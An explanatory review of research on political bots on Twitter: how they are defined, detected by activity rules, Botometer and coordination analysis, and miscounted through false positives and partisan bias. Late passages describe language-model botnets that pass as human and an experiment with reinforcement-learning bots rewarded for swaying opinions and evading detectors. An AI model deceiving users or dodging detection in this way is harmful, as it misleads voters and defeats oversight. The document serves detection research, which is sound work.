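# Political bots on social media: how they are found, sorted by political lean, and tested for effects on elections

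## What political bots are and how they came to be studied

A political bot is a social media account that is run wholly or partly by software and posts or amplifies political messages while passing for a person. Some write their own posts, but many only repeat other people's to make a candidate or cause look more popular than it is. The first published cases date from 2010, and public concern became widespread after the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union and the American presidential election later that year. Since then, researchers have tried to count the bots, work out which side they favoured, and find out whether they changed anyone's vote. Most of this work covers Twitter (called X since 2023) from 2016 to 2020.

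Researchers define social bots differently. *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) describes a social bot as an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people on social media, trying to imitate them and possibly to alter their behaviour. Ferrara's later overview, *Bots, elections, and social media*, requires that software "predominantly" control the account, while *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes any account that is even partly automated. *Manufacturing Consensus*, Woolley's 2018 doctoral dissertation on the 2016 US election, also defines political bots by their purpose, which is to manipulate public opinion through automated profiles.

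It is easier to define political bots by what they post than by their owners' motives, because nobody can determine motive from an account's posts. An account that posts every four minutes through the night is probably using software, but observers can only guess what its owner hopes to achieve. Political bots defined this way can be harmless. For example, Woolley interviewed a Chicago software engineer whose Twitter bot posted facts about nuclear weapons from an open database. The bot had more than 50,000 followers and did not pretend to be human.

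### Twitter's vocabulary and its data

A Twitter user's followers are the accounts that have chosen to receive that user's posts, or tweets, in their feed. A retweet shares another user's post with one's own followers. A hashtag is a word with # in front of it that labels a post's topic, as #desen did for the Delaware Senate race in 2010. A mention is @ followed by a user's name, which draws that user's attention to the post.

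Bots depend on these features because a new account has no followers, so its posts reach almost nobody unless it addresses people directly, joins a popular hashtag or gets somebody to retweet it. Researchers also depend on them, using hashtags to gather posts on one subject and retweets to trace posts from account to account. A retweet is fairly good evidence that the original post appeared in the retweeter's feed, while a mention is weaker evidence that a post was seen, since the person mentioned may never notice it.

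People used Twitter through its website, while bots connected through its application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs exchange data, as *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (Howard and Kollanyi, 2016) explained. Twitter kept the API open and encouraged outside developers to build on it, which made automation easy. The API also let researchers download posts in bulk. Facebook offered them nothing comparable, so virtually all bot studies were done on Twitter, according to *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018). This left a large gap in the research, since Facebook had more than two billion users at the time.

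Even the Twitter data was incomplete. The free stream supplied at most one percent of public posts at any moment, Twitter did not disclose how it sampled them, and Howard and Kollanyi concluded that they could not report the total number of bots in the Brexit debate. Twitter dismissed academic findings, saying that the API did not reflect what users actually saw.

In 2023 X ended free data access for researchers, so the detailed evidence comes largely from before then. Cresci and colleagues point out that bot operators lost much less, since they can run accounts from cheap or virtual phones without using the API. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but as of July 2025 Cresci and colleagues judged the resulting programmes far more limited than the old access.

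### Accounts that resemble political bots

In coverage of 2016, the press often used "Russian bots" for accounts that people ran by hand. A troll account is one that a person, often a paid one, runs under a false identity. The best-known examples came from the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company near St Petersburg that reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers posting under invented names. Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer the term "sockpuppets" because "troll" already had another meaning online and because people in some countries, such as Poland, use "troll" and "bot" interchangeably.

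Researchers often call an account a cyborg when a person and a program run it together. Early in 2016 Woolley tracked several Twitter accounts that shared near-identical conservative material every three to five minutes, day and night. The registration details of a website in their profiles led him to a retired software developer on the American east coast. After Woolley contacted him, the man put his real name on the accounts and announced that he was not a bot but a person who believed in conservatism. The beliefs were his own, but the posting rate suggests that he used software to share them.

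Fake followers are accounts sold to customers who want a larger follower count. They need not post anything, so a program that looks for synchronised retweeting would probably miss them. Ferrara and colleagues mention allegations that several prominent politicians have bought fake followers.

A botnet is a group of bots under one operator, the person or organisation that controls them. Thomas, Grier and Paxson documented a botnet of 25,860 fraudulent accounts that sent 440,793 tweets to disrupt conversation after the announcement of Russia's parliamentary election results. In computer security, "botnet" means a network of hijacked computers, and "bot" also covers programs that index the web for search engines. These different meanings lead to mistakes. Writers on political bots often open with the statistic that bots generate half or more of all internet traffic, but Gorwa and Guilbeault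 note that such figures mostly concern indexing programs and similar software, which don't interact with people. Howard and Kollanyi repeat one of these figures in their Brexit paper.

Coordinated accounts act together in ways unlikely to arise by chance, and people can run them entirely by hand. Woolley cites reporting on private pro-Trump "rooms" on Twitter, whose members agreed on messages and then retweeted one another. The rooms' rule was to tweet manually. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* found some bots in the 2017 Senate race in Alabama but attributed more of the traffic to organised activists.

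Some accounts don't fit neatly under any of these labels. During the 2017 British general election, volunteers let software post political messages from their own real profiles. The volunteers presumably agreed with the messages, but a program sent them. Under Cresci and colleagues' definition, these accounts are bots. Under Ferrara's, they are bots only if the program does most of the posting, and under Woolley's, it depends on whether ordinary campaigning counts as manipulation. A researcher who sees a few hundred of these profiles post the same sentence in the same minute could easily mistake them for a botnet. Woolley heard of a similar case in Michigan, where a Bernie Sanders supporter used a bot on the dating app Tinder to tell her matches why they should vote for him.

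Language models have since removed one of the practical differences between bots and trolls. In 2018 Gorwa and Guilbeault wrote that typical social bots posted prepared messages or copied other users, and could not hold a conversation. Fluent replies therefore suggested that a person ran the account. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (2026), an article Ferrara first published in 2023, describes bots whose replies are increasingly hard to tell from human ones. Bots and trolls are still defined by who or what runs the account, but readers can no longer tell much about that from fluent replies.

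### The first cases

On 15 January 2010, four days before a special election for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, somebody created nine Twitter accounts within 15 minutes. They had names like "CoakleyAgainstU", after the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. Over 138 minutes they sent 929 tweets to 573 users. Each tweet linked to a newly registered website that used a recording of Coakley out of context to claim that she opposed employing Catholics in emergency rooms. Twitter detected the automation and suspended all nine accounts.

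In *The Fake News Spreading Plague*, Mustafaraj and Metaxas (2017) explain that they could reconstruct the operator's method because they happened to be collecting every tweet that named either candidate. The operator had chosen recipients who were already interested in the race, 96 percent of whom had tweeted about it in the few hours before the messages began. Of the 573 recipients, 143 retweeted the message to an estimated audience of 61,732 followers. Coakley lost to the Republican Scott Brown.

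The case prompted a team at Indiana University to build Truthy, a system for spotting astroturf, a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement but comes from one person or organisation. Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues (2010), in *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams*, ran it on about 305 million tweets from the weeks before that year's midterm elections. They found about ten bots smearing Chris Coons, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Delaware. The bots sent thousands of tweets linking to one website, and varied the hashtags and web addresses to stop Twitter from recognising the duplicates. They also repeatedly mentioned the same few popular users, to make it look to each of them as if several independent people were sharing the news. Most of the accounts led back to the man who ran the website.

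Another account, @PeaceKaren_25, sent over 10,000 tweets in four months, nearly all supporting Republican candidates, and a second account retweeted every one. For a time, the pair's tweets appeared on the first page of Google's results for "gopleader". These were small operations, though, and few of the suspicious campaigns that Truthy found grew explosively, as viral messages do.

Political bots were a specialist subject until 2016. Howard and Kollanyi published their paper on the Brexit debate in June, just before the vote, and Alessandro Bessi and Ferrara published a study of the American presidential campaign shortly before Donald Trump won the election. In May 2017 two former senior officials, Sally Yates and James Clapper, testified to Congress about Russian interference, and Senator Sheldon Whitehouse summed up the methods as "propaganda, fake news, trolls, and bots". By the time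 *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* was published in 2019, a Pew Research Center survey had found that 66 percent of Americans had heard of social bots.

### Two lines of research

Samuel Woolley and Philip Howard came from communication studies. Their project began at the University of Washington and moved to Oxford, where Howard led it with funding from the European Research Council from 2015 to 2020. Woolley writes that the team coined the term "political bot". He and Howard also named the wider subject "computational propaganda", which means using algorithms, automation and human effort to deliberately spread misleading information over social media.

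They combined fieldwork with counts of tweets. For *Manufacturing Consensus*, Woolley spent more than nine months around the 2016 campaign and interviewed over 40 people, including campaign consultants, journalists and hobbyists who built bots at home. Howard and Kollanyi collected about 1.5 million tweets on the referendum from one week in June and singled out the accounts that posted at least 50 times a day. The project calls such accounts highly automated, although a very busy person could also post that often. The two most active accounts, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, supported opposite sides, but both mechanically retweeted messages from their own camp and wrote nothing new.

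The Oxford team could publish such counts while a campaign was still under way, but with less scrutiny. The project's fact sheets, unlike its journal articles, were not peer reviewed, according to a note in *Junk News & Information Sharing During the 2019 UK General Election* (2020).

Emilio Ferrara was a computer scientist in the same Indiana group that had built Truthy. He and his colleagues treated bot detection as a classification problem. They trained an algorithm on thousands of known bots and known humans to find the combinations of features, such as the timing of posts, the wording and the pattern of contacts, that distinguished the two. In 2014 the group released Bot or Not?, the first public program of this kind for Twitter. Ferrara later moved to the University of Southern California and used its successor to study elections, along with network analysis, which maps who retweets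 and replies to whom.

Woolley could ask builders what their bots were for, but could not learn much from 40 interviews about how common bots were. A detection program can check tens of thousands of accounts, but it only estimates whether they are automated and does not identify who runs them. Neither method involves observing voters. Howard and Kollanyi wrote that it was "difficult to say" how far the discussion on social media shaped public opinion, or what influence bots had on it.

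### What "bots swayed the election" requires

That caution often disappeared in public debate, where the presence of bots came to stand for their influence. The statement that bots swayed an election in fact joins five claims:

1. The accounts are automated.
2. They favour one side.
3. People who can vote in that election see their posts.
4. Some of those people change their minds, or change their decision whether to vote at all.
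5. Enough votes change to alter the result.

Each claim needs its own evidence. In the Massachusetts case, the automation is about as certain as it ever gets, because Twitter itself detected it, and every message attacked Coakley. The evidence for the third claim is 143 retweets and an audience of 61,732, but that audience figure counts followers who could have seen the message, not how many read it or lived in Massachusetts. There is no evidence for the fourth and fifth claims. Science News later wrote that it was impossible to say whether the messages influenced the outcome, and Coakley's loss is not evidence either way.

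Messages can also reach voters indirectly. The journalist John Carney passed on the Coakley tweets because they amazed him ("Wow! Political Tweetbots!"), and repeated tweets about the candidates also appeared in Google's search results. A study that counts only a bot's own followers would miss both routes. Bots are also not always meant to persuade. The Russian botnet was meant to drown out a conversation, and showing that it mattered would require evidence about what people failed to hear or to organise.

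Researchers have studied the five claims very unevenly. In *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley reviewed the field and found many studies showing bots at work in political discussion but few that tied them to electoral outcomes, and concluded that evidence of large effects offline "remains slim". Cresci and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They explain that researchers have put nearly all their effort into detecting bots and describing their behaviour, and have left the bots' impact largely unmeasured.

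## Deciding which accounts are automated

Twitter's data did not record whether a person or a program ran an account, so researchers had to infer this from what the account did in public. They relied on four kinds of evidence: how much an account posts, how closely it resembles known bots, whether it acts in step with other accounts, and whether the platform later removed it. All four require a collection of tweets, and how researchers gather them affects how many bots they find.

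### Collecting the posts

Many election studies used Twitter's free live stream. Researchers supplied a list of words or hashtags, and Twitter sent them matching tweets as users posted them, up to a ceiling of one percent of all tweets. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) followed 47 hashtags this way from 1 to 9 November 2016 and gathered 19.4 million tweets. On Election Day, the busiest day, about 170,000 tweets arrived an hour and the collection hit the ceiling, so Twitter withheld an unknown number of tweets. The missing tweets lower the totals for the accounts that posted them, which should make the most active accounts look less active than they were.

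The choice of search terms matters at least as much. In *Red Bots Do It Better*, Luceri, Deb and colleagues (2019) used five terms for the 2018 US midterm elections, including "elections" and "midterm", and then had to remove tweets about Cameroon, Kenya, Indian political parties and college midterm exams. In *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021) collected British tweets with the single word "Brexit". They used 11 terms for the American election and acknowledge that they may have missed tweets that used only the short form "MAGA".

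A sample of tweets collected by hashtag probably contains a larger share of bots than political Twitter as a whole, because it misses people who discuss an election without hashtags but includes nearly every bot built to promote a hashtag. Cleaning the data can instead lower the bot count. Gorodnichenko and colleagues dropped tweets that contained only a link, mainly to exclude news outlets, but this would also have removed any bot that posted only links.

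Twitter's search interface let researchers find tweets from months earlier, but a search returns only what is still on the site. Once Twitter suspends an account, its tweets disappear from the results, so a researcher who waits will find fewer bots. Live collection preserves the tweets, but a detection program that has to look up the account afterwards can't do so once Twitter has suspended it. Luceri and colleagues could not get a bot score for 35,029 accounts, and Twitter had suspended 99.4 percent of them.

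### Activity rules

The simplest test is to count an account's posts. Kollanyi and colleagues applied the Oxford project's cut-off of 50 posts a day, which meant at least 450 tweets with the tracked hashtags over the nine days they studied. The average account in their sample posted once every two days, while the top 20 averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day. A person is unlikely to keep up 1,300 tweets a day by hand but could reach 50 by retweeting. Kollanyi and colleagues also point out that the rule misses bots that lie dormant or post only occasionally.

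The result depends on the hashtag list, because the rule counts only tweets that contain a tracked hashtag. An account that posted about the election 200 times a day without using one would have a count of zero. Adding a few popular hashtags to the list could raise an enthusiastic person's count above the threshold even if that person behaved no differently.

Gorodnichenko and colleagues instead look at each account one day at a time. They flag the account for that day if any one of these conditions holds:

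1. It posts an unusually large number of tweets, with the threshold set at 10.
2. It posts at least five tweets between midnight and 6 a.m., in British time for Brexit and US Eastern time for the American election.
3. It posts the same text three or more times.
4. It is new and has an unusually high daily average for its age, again with a threshold of 10. "New" means opened on or after the day the referendum was announced, or 15 July 2016 for the American sample.

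An account flagged on more than half of its days in the sample counts as a bot.

The threshold of 10 comes from Haustein and colleagues, who found that people averaged about two tweets a day with a standard deviation of two, so 10 is four standard deviations above that average. But they studied accounts that tweet academic papers, and people arguing about a referendum may post more. The night-time condition is also a problem because midnight in New York is nine in the evening in California. Gorodnichenko and colleagues repeated the analysis in Pacific time and got similar results.

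The majority-of-days condition seems harsh on brief visitors. Someone who posted a dozen tweets on a single night would have one flagged day out of one, and so would apparently count as a bot. In one alternative version, the researchers required at least three days of activity and all four signs together. Their later statistical results were similar, though the number of bots must have fallen.

The most inventive check of the labelling rule used football. On 11 June 2016, England played Russia and Wales played Slovakia in the European Championship. During the matches, accounts labelled human tweeted much less about Brexit, while tweets about it from accounts labelled bots hardly changed. This is decent evidence for the rule, because the rule doesn't use any information about football. But the accounts labelled bots could also have belonged to people who were too absorbed in the referendum,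 or too far from Britain, to watch.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier does not need a threshold for each kind of behaviour, because it learns from labelled examples which combinations of features matter. The best known is the Indiana group's Bot or Not?, later renamed Botometer. In *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, its developers describe how it worked:

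1. Botometer downloaded an account's profile and recent activity from Twitter.
2. It converted them into more than 1,000 numbers. They covered six areas: the profile, the account's contacts, its network of retweets and mentions, the timing of its posts, their wording, and their emotional tone.
3. It passed the numbers to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each classify the account as bot or human.
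4. The share of trees that chose "bot" became the bot score, from 0 to 1.

One Botometer feature compared an account's lifetime posting rate with its recent one. An account that appears to have tweeted once a day for five years but tweeted 500 times on each of the last two days has probably been deleting its old posts.

Botometer's training data determined which bots it could recognise. The developers trained the first version on accounts caught with honeypots, dummy accounts that posted gibberish on the assumption that only bots would follow them. For version 3, released in May 2018, they listed 57,155 bots. Nearly 22,000 of these were pornography bots, and only 62 came from the set of automated political accounts. Researchers who used Botometer to study elections were therefore assuming that political bots resembled spam bots and fake followers.

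To classify accounts from their scores, researchers must choose a cut-off, and many studies used 0.5. Users tended to misread a score of 0.3 as a 30 percent chance that the account was a bot, when it meant that 30 percent of the trees had classified it as one. For version 3, the developers made the scores readable as probabilities by fitting a curve that converts each raw score into the share of training accounts with that score that were bots. The accounts stayed in the same order, but 0.5 on the new scale no longer corresponded to 0.5 on the old one.

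Luceri and colleagues lowered their cut-off to 0.3 because, by their reading of the developers' curve, 0.3 in version 3 was as sensitive as 0.5 had been in earlier versions. They added that bots had become more sophisticated, which also favoured a lower cut-off.

The conversion keeps their study comparable with older ones, but it also reveals how generous the old cut-off was. The adjusted scores assume that about half of all accounts are bots, as in the training data. To correct for this, the developers used Bayes' theorem, which combines the evidence from a score *S* with the base rate, the true share of bots among the accounts being checked:

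P(bot | S) = P(S | bot) × P(bot) ÷ [P(S | bot) × P(bot) + P(S | human) × P(human)]

They set the base rate at 15 percent, from an earlier estimate for Twitter. An account with an adjusted score of exactly 0.3 then has a probability of being a bot of (0.3 × 0.15) ÷ (0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.85), or about 7 percent. Accounts with higher scores are more likely to be bots, but those just above the cut-off are mostly people. There may have been many such accounts, since Luceri and colleagues' distribution of scores had small peaks near 0.3.

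Researchers also used Botometer to check simpler rules. Gorodnichenko and colleagues report that it gave similar results to their own rule for 90 percent of the accounts in their Brexit sample. This figure does not establish that the two methods picked out the same bots. Their rule labelled only 0.24 percent of the accounts as bots, so a method that labelled every account human would have matched it more than 99 percent of the time.

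### Detecting coordination

Activity rules and classifiers of this kind assess each account separately, so they miss botnets whose members each look ordinary. Coordination detection compares accounts with one another. The researcher chooses a trace, such as when an account posts, which links it shares or which tweets it repeats, and calculates how similar each pair of accounts is. The researcher then groups accounts with unusually similar traces into clusters.

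*Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* describes several methods that look for accounts behaving alike. DeBot looks for accounts that tweet in sync. An earlier method from Cresci and colleagues turns each account's history into a string of letters. If A stands for an original tweet, R for a retweet and P for a reply, a morning's activity might read ARRPRRA. Short strings often match by accident, but if 40 accounts share the same sequence of 200 letters, the most likely explanation is that a single program runs them all.

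These methods need no labelled examples, so they can find kinds of bots that nobody has seen before. They take a lot of computation, though, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. Luceri and colleagues' million users would make about 500 billion pairs. The researcher also has to decide how much similarity is suspicious, and a threshold that works for one campaign may not work for another. Even a correct result shows only that the accounts acted together. The private pro-Trump rooms that agreed on messages and tweeted them by hand could produce much the same pattern as a botnet.

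### Using the platform's removals

Platforms have information that outsiders lack, such as the addresses people log in from. Researchers have used some of this information indirectly, by recording account names during a campaign and checking later which accounts are gone. Gorodnichenko and colleagues found that half of the accounts they had labelled bots had disappeared, compared with around 20 percent in random samples of those they had labelled human.

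The difference suggests that their rule detects something real. But removal alone is a poor way to label bots. Twitter suspended people for harassment as well as for automation, and the figures also include users who closed their own accounts. An account that survived may also be a bot that Twitter had not caught. If removal defined a bot, half the accounts that Gorodnichenko and colleagues classed as bots would count as human, and so many of those they classed as human would count as bots that the totals would be very different.

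### One account, several verdicts

A hypothetical account was opened in 2011 and has a photograph, a short biography and 600 followers. In the nine days around an election, it posts 30 tweets a day with tracked hashtags, nearly all of them retweets. In this example, Botometer version 3 gives it a score of 0.4.

| Test | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50-a-day rule (Kollanyi and colleagues) | 270 tweets, below the required 450 | Not highly automated |
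| Daily flags (Gorodnichenko and colleagues) | More than 10 tweets on every day | Bot |
| Botometer, cut-off 0.5 | Score of 0.4 | Human |
| Botometer, cut-off 0.3 (Luceri and colleagues) | Score of 0.4 | Bot |
| Coordination | Depends on what other accounts did | Part of a network if dozens of others retweeted the same posts within seconds; otherwise nothing |

An account that retweets every morning and evening could belong to a retired man or to a program set to post at a modest rate. None of the tests for automation can settle which, because none of them directly observes whether software is running the account.

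The 50-a-day rule also catches some accounts that Gorodnichenko and colleagues' rule misses. If an account posted 225 tweets on each of two days and one tweet on each of the other seven, it would pass 450 tweets and count as highly automated under the 50-a-day rule. Gorodnichenko and colleagues' rule would call it human because only two of its nine days would be flagged.

Over a whole election, different methods can give very different bot counts. The 50-a-day rule picked out 4,160 of 3.7 million accounts in 2016, or about 0.1 percent, while Botometer with a cut-off of 0.3 labelled 21.1 percent of accounts as bots in 2018. Bots may have become more common in two years, but surely not 200 times more common, so most of the gap must come from the method. A classifier can label accounts that tweeted only once, which an activity rule would miss.

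### What remained after 2023

Twitter's academic programme had given university researchers free access to live and historical tweets (USC Viterbi, 2022). NPR Illinois (2023) reported in February that Twitter would begin charging for its API, starting at $100 a month, but would exempt users who tweeted fewer than 1,500 times a month. That is about 50 tweets a day, so a bot that stayed just under the Oxford cut-off could still post for free.

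Botometer could no longer download accounts and score them on request. Its successor, Botometer X, supplies archived scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to the notes to *Botometer X Python API* from OSoMe, the Indiana observatory that maintains the program. An archived score describes an account as it was then, even if the account has since been sold or automated. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* adds that users can calculate new scores if they provide the data themselves, but that data is now difficult to get.

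Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data that is already public on X, TikTok and other very large platforms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data. In both cases the research must concern risks within the European Union, so a study purely of an American election might not qualify.

### Accounts that use language models

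The first large network of language-model bots was found because its operator didn't check what the bots posted. ChatGPT refuses some requests with a stock phrase, and the bots posted these refusals along with its other output. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used the phrase. They inspected 100 by hand and judged that 76 were probably people quoting or discussing ChatGPT. Among the rest, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three dubious websites, including fox8.news. They then collected every account that linked to those sites and named the resulting 1,140 bots the fox8 network.

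The network mostly promoted cryptocurrency rather than politics, but it is a useful test of detection methods. The accounts posted original tweets, replies and retweets, and used selfies stolen from other sites. Most were more than seven years old. Botometer classified nearly all of them as human. Yang and Menczer write that even experts could not easily identify the bots one at a time, but that they could be identified as a group by their shared links, similar hashtags and many mutual follows.

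Programs that detect machine-written text did little better than Botometer. GPTZero gave almost every tweet a score near zero, including the refusals. OpenAI's own detector separated the fox8 bots from known humans fairly well, so Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 random accounts, and it labelled 815 as bots. They examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts and found that only a few looked suspicious and many had posted very little. Tweets consisting of "thank you" or "amen" were enough to exceed the cut-off.

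In a more recent test, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, compared a new detector with 11 older systems on two sets of language-model accounts, the fox8 bots and a simulated set called BotSim-24. Several of the older systems did well on fox8 but much worse on BotSim-24. SEBot's accuracy, for instance, fell from 93 percent to 60. The new detector, which combines profile information, behaviour and signs of machine-written text, reached 98.5 percent on fox8 and 97.5 percent on BotSim-24.

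These figures would probably not carry over to a live election. Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test accounts, so they trained their program on some fox8 bots and tested it on others from the same operator. The human accounts used for comparison came from datasets assembled years earlier. Profile information alone was as accurate as the full system on fox8 and more accurate on BotSim-24, which suggests that the program could identify bots without using their tweets, perhaps by learning what this botnet's profiles looked like. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) criticises random sampling in bot benchmarks for inflating results. It recommends training on one election and testing on later discussion, and including very active but genuine users among the humans.

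Other researchers have looked for signs of automation that a language model cannot disguise by rewriting an account's posts. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, trained one classifier on features such as an account's age, follower counts and username, and another on its text. Each classifier was scored on how often it ranked a random bot above a random human, so guessing would score 0.5. The account-history classifier scored 0.977 and the text classifier 0.830. When Katyal altered the bots' tweets to resemble human ones, the text classifier's score fell, while the account-history classifier's score hardly changed.

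This was an easy test, though. Katyal used 2,432 older Twitter accounts and simulated the rewriting instead of using real language-model bots. In this sample, 46 percent of the humans had a verified badge, compared with 1 percent of the bots. Operators can also buy old accounts, as Katyal acknowledges, and the age of most fox8 accounts would have made them look more human.

Bots can also learn to avoid a detector. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots among its 305 accounts. The bots' software had learned by trial and error, with rewards for gaining human followers and shifting their opinions, and penalties whenever a detector got a bot suspended. Participants reported the accounts they suspected each day, but they were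 not good at it. Men scored 0.45 and women 0.44 on a scale that combines how many bots people found with how many of their reports were right, where 1 is perfect. Combining their reports with AI detectors' output worked better than using either alone, although only 86 of the 225 recruits took an active part.

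## How often bot detection is wrong

Every detector misses some bots and flags some people as bots. People far outnumber bots on Twitter, so a detector that wrongly flags only a small share of people can still flag more people than bots.

### Why rare bots are hard to count

A detector's true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of bots that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of human accounts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

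If 5 percent of a million accounts are bots, a detector with a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent would correctly flag 40,000 bots and wrongly flag 95,000 human accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 40,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Humans | 95,000 | 855,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 135,000 flagged accounts, 40,000 are bots and the rest belong to people, so precision is about 30 percent. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report a bot share of 13.5 percent, nearly three times the true figure.

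A researcher who knows both error rates can recover the true share. If *q* is the flagged share, *p* the true share of bots, *T* the true-positive rate and *F* the false-positive rate, then:

q = T × p + F × (1 − p)

p = (q − F) ÷ (T − F)

Here, (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) gives 0.05, the correct 5 percent. But the result is very sensitive to *F*, the false-positive rate. If the researcher assumed it was 8 percent, the formula would give a bot share of 7.6 percent, and at 12 percent it would give 2.2 percent.

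If none of the million accounts were bots, the same detector would still flag 100,000 people, giving an estimated bot share of 10 percent. The correction also fails if bots improve until the detector catches only 10 percent of them, because it then flags bots and people at the same rate, and the flagged share is 10 percent whatever the true share. Botometer may already be that poor at detecting the fox8 bots, which used language models.

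Papers also use "false positive rate" to mean different things. *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide by three of the program's developers, uses it for the share of flagged accounts that are human. In the example above, that share is 70 percent, while the false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of human accounts that are flagged, is 10 percent.

### Errors that differ by political side

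Suppose 100,000 left-leaning and 100,000 right-leaning people discuss an election, with no bots on either side. If a detector wrongly flags 8 percent of the left and 12 percent of the right, it will report 8,000 bots on the left and 12,000 on the right, so the right will appear to have 50 percent more bots.

This error is proportionally smaller when some of the accounts are real bots, but it doesn't disappear. If 5 percent of the accounts on each side were bots and the detector caught 80 percent of them, it would flag 11,600 accounts on the left and 15,400 on the right, or 33 percent more, even though both sides had the same number of bots. A detector that caught one side's bots more often would add a second distortion.

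There are two reasons to expect detectors' error rates to differ between left- and right-leaning accounts. First, many detectors learn from accounts that people labelled by hand, and *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that people tend to take accounts they disagree with for bots. Second, the paper reports that the 62 political bots in Botometer's training data were all run by one person to amplify the American right. They probably had little effect among tens of thousands of accounts, but there were no left-leaning political bots to balance them.

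Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, point to another possible source of bias. The training data included accounts labelled as bots for joining "follow trains", which human activists use to gain followers quickly. If one side used follow trains more, the program might flag more of its human supporters.

The main tests of Botometer compare countries, professions and datasets but do not give error rates by political side, so the size and direction of the political bias are unknown. A modest difference between the numbers of left-wing and right-wing bots could therefore come entirely from the detector.

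### Botometer tested on known accounts

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested version 3 of Botometer on 4,134 accounts already identified as human or automated. The humans included 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The bots included 928 mostly self-declared ones, many from the online catalogue Botwiki, and 27 that posted in German. The remaining 2,161 accounts were humans and bots that Botometer's developers had labelled by hand. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser requested a daily score for every account from 3 March to 2 June 2019.

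Across the whole collection, Botometer scored a random bot higher than a random human 85 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent in its developers' original tests. Against self-declared bots, the figure was 93 percent for members of Congress but only 77 percent for German politicians. Language alone may not explain the gap, because these were Botometer's "universal" scores, which ignore the wording of posts. The English-language score did even worse at separating German politicians from German bots.

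Those figures do not depend on how common bots are, but precision does. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore resampled their accounts so that 15 percent were bots, the estimate for Twitter that Botometer's developers used. They then applied a cut-off of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had chosen:

| Accounts | Precision | Share of bots caught |
|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 59% | 20% |
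| German politicians and self-declared bots | 24% | 10% |

For the whole collection, these figures imply a false-positive rate of only about 2.5 percent, yet 41 percent of the flagged accounts were human. The program would also have put the bot share at about 5 percent when it was really 15, because it missed four in five bots. A strict cut-off can therefore undercount bots and still flag many people.

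The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27 percent of the self-declared bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. The same happened to 7 percent of the German politicians but fewer than 1 percent of the members of Congress. Some change was inevitable because Botometer based its scores on an account's latest 200 tweets. Still, two researchers who use the same cut-off in different weeks can get different lists of bots.

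Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have used automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76 and found only one possible case, a woman whose Facebook posts also went out automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had barely tweeted.

An obvious weakness of the test is that politicians and self-declared bots are not typical of the accounts in an election debate. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser chose them because they expected clear cases to be easy for the program. That expectation is reasonable for the bots, since covert bots should be harder to catch than self-declared ones. It is less convincing for the politicians, because the program may rate an ordinary voter who tweets every day as more human than a member of parliament who never does.

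Rauchfleisch and Kaiser concluded only that researchers should check Botometer's results by hand, not that they should abandon it. They acknowledged that version 4 performed better overall. The developers added accounts from this test to version 4's training data, which presumably improved the program but also meant that nobody could use those accounts to test it independently.

### Checking the accounts that studies counted

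Computer scientist Florian Gallwitz and data journalist Michael Kreil reported in *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, a 2019 opinion article, that Botometer flagged as bots seven of 68 Nobel laureates, 60 of 515 members of the German parliament and a third of 396 employees of the German news agency dpa. Their 2022 paper reported that Botometer also flagged 18 percent of a group of Reuters journalists. It missed many real bots too, including 61 percent of those from Botwiki.

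In April 2018 the program flagged 47 percent of the members of Congress on Twitter, but by May 2019 it flagged only 0.4 percent. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's good results for Congress, from the same spring, came partly from testing the program on accounts used to train it.

Error rates for laureates and journalists can't be applied directly to ordinary users. Gallwitz and Kreil's better evidence comes from inspecting accounts that Botometer flagged in the kinds of data researchers study. They first repeated a study by Tobias Keller and Ulrike Klinger, who had reported that 9.9 percent of the followers of seven German parties were bots during the 2017 election campaign. With the same cut-off of 0.76, Gallwitz and Kreil got 51.8 percent in 2019. Botometer's developers had rescaled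 its scores in 2018, which may explain part of the increase.

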